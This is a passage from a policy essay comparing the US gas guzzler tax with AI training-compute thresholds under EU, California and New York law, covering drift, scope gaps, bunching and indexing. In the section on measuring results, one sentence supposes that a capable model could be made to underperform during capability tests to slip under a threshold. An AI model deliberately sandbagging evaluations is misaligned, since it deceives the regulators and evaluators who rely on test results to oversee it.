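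*Data-Centric AI Governance* adds that most commercial developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to rely on estimates. This is a problem for public debate, but less so for a regulator with legal powers. The AI Act requires providers to document their compute use and hand over the records on request. Erben and colleagues would also require providers to report both the hardware-based and the design-based figures, since a company that understated one would have to falsify the other to match.

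Heim and his co-authors concede a good deal to Hooker in their 2025 study for the Commission. They accept that the link between the first stage of training and capability has weakened, and that nobody understands well how capability relates to systemic risk. They still call compute the best proxy available before a model is deployed, because the alternatives do worse on the same requirements. Benchmark scores, for example, are available only after training.

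This answers Hooker only where compute decides which models get a closer look. The EU comes closest to this, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 allows neither. A wealthy company has no obligations under the act for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is, unless the company has another model above 10^26. The revenue test doesn't fix this, because it applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

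Even a compute threshold used only as a first filter has to be updated as models grow. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described 10^26 as above the frontier, but Grok-3, released a month earlier, had used more than four times that much compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2026, about four to eight times as many as Erben and colleagues think it should pick out.

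## Where the comparison with AI compute holds and where it fails

Most parts of the gas guzzler tax have a counterpart in AI compute thresholds. The two are closely alike in setting a fixed number and in leaving some products outside the rule. The comparison is weaker for how products change over time, and weakest for what happens once the rule applies. The maker of a gas guzzler pays a known sum, while an AI developer has to find out whether its model is dangerous.

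| Part | Gas guzzler tax | AI compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Fuel economy, a result | Training compute, an input |
| Drift | Cars improved out of the taxed range | Spending lifts models above the threshold; efficiency lets capable models stay below it |
| Left out | Light trucks | Compute used to run models; specialised models |
| Behaviour near the threshold | Strong bunching | No documented case |
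| Effect of crossing | A tax on each car | Duties to report, and often to test and manage risk |
| Who can change the number | Congress | The Commission in the EU; the legislatures in California and New York |

### Measuring a result and measuring an input

Fuel economy is very nearly what Congress wanted to change, because a car's mpg rating shows how much fuel it burns per mile. Training compute is only an input to a model, so the closest equivalent for cars would be a tax on engine size. Larger engines usually burn more fuel, but the relationship is loose and shifts as engines improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is a step further away. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank with some industry funding, objects that a training compute threshold departs from the technology-neutral definition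 of AI systems that the EU's AI Act began with.

Such objections suggest measuring what models can do directly, but a threshold based on a direct measure could still become outdated. The guzzler tax measured fuel economy directly, and its fixed threshold fell from 80 percent of the average car's fuel economy in 1986 to 57 percent in 2017.

A fixed test score would also have become outdated. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that researchers use to test reasoning. According to Erben and colleagues, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80 percent of them right. By 2023, researchers using better training data had got 63 percent from a model with 125 million parameters. A law that covered every model scoring above 60 percent would first have covered the largest models and later tiny ones too, though tiny models still can't reason across subjects as large ones do.

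AI tests are also less settled than the car test, which EPA was already using before Congress passed the tax. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that researchers disagree about how to test capabilities and that small changes to a question's wording can change the results a lot. A carmaker avoids the tax by scoring higher, which usually takes a better car, but a developer would avoid a capability threshold by scoring lower, and might cheat by making a capable model underperform during the test.

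The comparability requirement keeps a mile per gallon close to what it meant in 1975, but no rule keeps the unit of compute constant. The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, while California's also counts integer operations. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write simply "operations". The distinction could come to matter for models built like BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. Erben and colleagues estimate that the total for such a model could be about 38 times lower than the usual formula gives. A model the size of Llama 3.1 would then count as about 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. They derived the factor from energy use, so it is only a rough guide to the number of operations.

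### One drift for cars, two for AI

Cars moved slowly away from the taxed range, as the average car's fuel economy rose about 40 percent between 1986 and 2017. Training compute rises 40 percent in less than three months at a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the recent range.

Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. He reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. The number of models above 10^25 has since grown, which fits his prediction. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that the rules affect.

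Efficiency gains also let some capable AI models stay below the compute threshold, so a single number can cover too many models and too few at the same time. The guzzler tax did not have this problem. A single formula, such as 80 percent of the average car's fuel economy, would have kept its threshold in the same place relative to the average car.

No single formula can do that for AI, because the two drifts call for opposite changes. Heim and Koessler argue that even efficiency alone creates a dilemma. Better methods are a reason to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering the same capabilities, but also a reason to raise it, because they put those capabilities within reach of many small developers. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold never needs to fall faster than efficiency improves.

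Lawmakers have drafted one standard that follows the leading models and another that holds capability constant. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, because the drafters would have named a year if they had meant the leading models of that year. On that reading, the Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now too low.

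A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell threefold a year, that standard would have covered models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026. It would have held capability constant, but developers would have had to judge before training how well a finished model would perform. The legislature replaced it with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations in the final bill, which the governor vetoed.

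### Trucks, and the compute that laws leave out

The nearest AI counterpart to the truck exemption is the compute used to run a model after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary approach to frontier AI, and found that none of them imposes a duty based on this compute. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length. A model trained with 10^24 operations would be well below both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

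*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, as a good example of a proxy that went wrong. Reinforcement learning and run-time compute have both become more important since lawmakers adopted that proxy.

The comparison with trucks has limits. Congress chose to exempt trucks, whereas the first compute thresholds were set when training largely determined what a model could do. A model trained above the threshold also stays covered however long it runs, so the gap helps only models trained below it. An SUV buyer paid nothing extra for the exemption, while run-time compute costs money with every answer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, notes that this cost may deter companies from relying on run-time compute at large scale, but that doing so can still be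 worthwhile for a narrowly deployed model. A tool that answers a few valuable questions therefore suits this approach better than a mass-market chatbot.

Specialised models are a second gap. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission classes a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that designs molecules can fall outside that class and still be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers used it to look for toxic molecules.

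Biden's order gave models trained mainly on biological sequence data a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations, much as the CAFE standards gave trucks a separate number. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and a threshold low enough to reach them would also cover many developers.

For cars, the tax's scope at first mattered more than its fixed threshold. In 2006 the truck exemption kept about five times as many vehicles out of the tax as the threshold did, and by 2017 the two kept out about the same number. The exemption had existed from the start, whereas the threshold took decades to become outdated enough to have the same effect. A fixed threshold for AI compute goes out of date so much faster that it can do damage comparable to a gap in scope within a few years.

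For the EU, the threshold's level looks like the more pressing problem, since it already covers many older models. Scope probably matters more in California and New York, because a very capable model can still have used fewer than 10^26 operations. The car evidence can't show how much more, because SUVs drew buyers away from sedans by doing the same job, and nobody has measured how well a small model with a lot of run-time compute replaces a large one.

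### Behaviour near a compute threshold

No developer has been documented shrinking, splitting or misreporting a training run to stay below a compute threshold. This is weak evidence of good behaviour because the rules are new. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

Avoiding a threshold would often be easy. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could drop 5 percent of the training text and finish just below the EU threshold with almost the same model, much as a carmaker could add a belly pan or change the tyres to improve a car's fuel economy rating. The leading companies can't do this because their runs are many times too large. Any bunching just below the threshold should come from companies a step behind, which would choose runs near that size anyway. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 both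 came out in 2024, after negotiators had agreed on 10^25, and both exceeded it by a factor of two or more, but the duties had not yet begun.

Developers might also gain from the way regulators count compute. Erben and colleagues propose double reporting, with the geometric mean of the two figures as the official total. Figures of 1.2 × 10^25 and 0.8 × 10^25 would give 0.98 × 10^25, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so the presumption would not apply. Erben and colleagues would also excuse companies from tracking minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks. A run with a true total of nearly 1.25 × 10^25 could then come out below the threshold. The sales mix and the adjustment equation can similarly decide close cases for cars.

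Training compute is harder to count when a company combines models. If it builds one model out of ten, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total could be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, though they accept that this would let a company hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. They saw no evidence in 2025 that this would become common.

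Bunching could also appear at a separate threshold for modified models. Pinsent Masons describes draft EU guidance under which a company that alters someone else's model takes on duties if the alteration uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even if developers were bunching, outsiders would struggle to detect it. EPA rates cars to the nearest 0.1 mpg, less than half a percent at the threshold, and carmakers crossed notches with gains of about 0.17 mpg. Outside estimates of training compute, by contrast, can be wrong by a factor of two, enough to spread a sharp cluster over the whole range from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Regulators are not much better placed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

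A proper test would need several kinds of data:

- exact totals for models below the threshold as well as above it, because the notifications that developers send the Commission leave out the ones that stayed below
- the same totals for models from before the rules, or for models never offered in Europe, to show what the distribution looks like without a threshold
- hardware records from cloud companies, to check the developers' figures
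- test scores, since a model that does unusually well for its declared compute may have used more

The small number of AI models is a further obstacle. Sallee and Slemrod compared 249 car models just above and just below the steps in the tax. Suppose 20 AI models fall within a factor of two of a compute threshold, and each is equally likely to be on either side. At least 15 of them would have to be below it before chance became an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would put that many below it only about 2 percent of the time.

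### A tax on a known harm and a duty to look for one

The harm from an AI model can't be calculated the way a guzzler's extra fuel use can. A company that pays the guzzler tax has met its whole obligation, whereas Heim and Koessler write that regulators place duties on AI models because the models might be very risky.

Crossing a compute threshold therefore starts an inquiry, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that compute alone should never determine whether a risk is acceptable. The consequences of mistakes also differ. A car that is wrongly left untaxed wastes a few hundred gallons of fuel, but a dangerous model that is not examined could cause a disaster. If a harmless model is examined, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. This is a reason to set a compute threshold on the low side, provided that harmless models can later be exempted, as the EU allows.

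Unlike the gas guzzler tax, the EU AI Act includes a power to update its threshold, and Biden's order told the Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds "as needed on a regular basis". But the power to update a threshold does not guarantee that it will be updated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but the EU threshold has not changed. In April 2026 Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the act could keep up with the market. CAFE standards also went unchanged for a long time, even though the Transportation Department had the power to update them.

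The act's wording may make the Commission's decision harder, because it names more efficient hardware as a reason to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler object that cheaper chips allow more companies to train a model with 10^25 operations but do not make that model any more or less dangerous. The clause also omits better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them, both of which Heim and Koessler consider crucial.

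### Comparisons that other writers have made

Writers on compute thresholds do not appear to have used the guzzler tax, or any other fuel economy rule, as a precedent. Pistillo and colleagues mention cars only to explain the unit, likening the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled.

Discussions of taxing AI compute mention other taxes more often. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* opposes a general tax on computing and likens it to carbon taxes and excise taxes on cigarettes. Such a tax would apply to every unit of compute, so it would have no threshold that could become outdated.

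*Data taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the guzzler tax. Its illustrative version would tax any new model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as a leading model, and the tax would rise with the distance above that threshold. The threshold would move with the technology, and a model just over it would owe very little. Carter's 1977 draft of the guzzler tax had both features, but Congress removed them. The same page includes an objection to the whole approach: a carbon tax suits billions of scattered polluters, but perhaps fewer than 20 firms could meaningfully advance general AI capabilities, and a government can regulate 20 firms directly.

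### An index or a fixed number

One argument for indexing is that a fixed threshold can go unrevised for years. Congress left 22.5 mpg unchanged for 40 years, and the Commission has kept its 10^25 threshold through nearly three years of very rapid growth in AI compute. An indexed threshold changes automatically unless someone acts to stop it. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the index to the overall trend of the largest models instead of the single largest training run, so that one company can't move the threshold by timing its announcements. If the regulator published each year's figure well in advance, companies could still plan around it.

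Indexing a compute threshold would exempt increasingly powerful AI models without anyone having judged them safe, a problem that indexing would not have caused for cars. Effective compute is the amount a model would have needed if training methods had not improved since some earlier date. If the threshold rises 4.5-fold a year and training efficiency improves threefold, the effective compute of a model just below the threshold grows 13.5-fold a year. After two years it is about 180 times higher, compared with nine times higher under a fixed threshold.

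An index for the compute threshold would also need reliable data. A fuel economy index would follow an average calculated from official figures for every car sold. The size of the largest training run is often an outsider's estimate, and any error in it would become an error in the legal threshold. Lawmakers could not avoid this problem by defining the threshold in effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise against that for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure effective compute and a developer learns the result only after training.

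A fixed threshold is simple, and companies can rely on it when planning several years ahead. When a threshold meant for the largest models is too low, it covers too many models, and the companies affected have the same reason to press for a correction as those that had to report small mergers. Until it is corrected, regulators waste time and developers do unnecessary work. How much depends on the law. In the EU, the provider of every new model above 10^25 FLOP has testing and security duties unless it can rebut the presumption. In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million has lighter duties, mainly to publish a transparency report and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, so a threshold that is too low does much less harm there.
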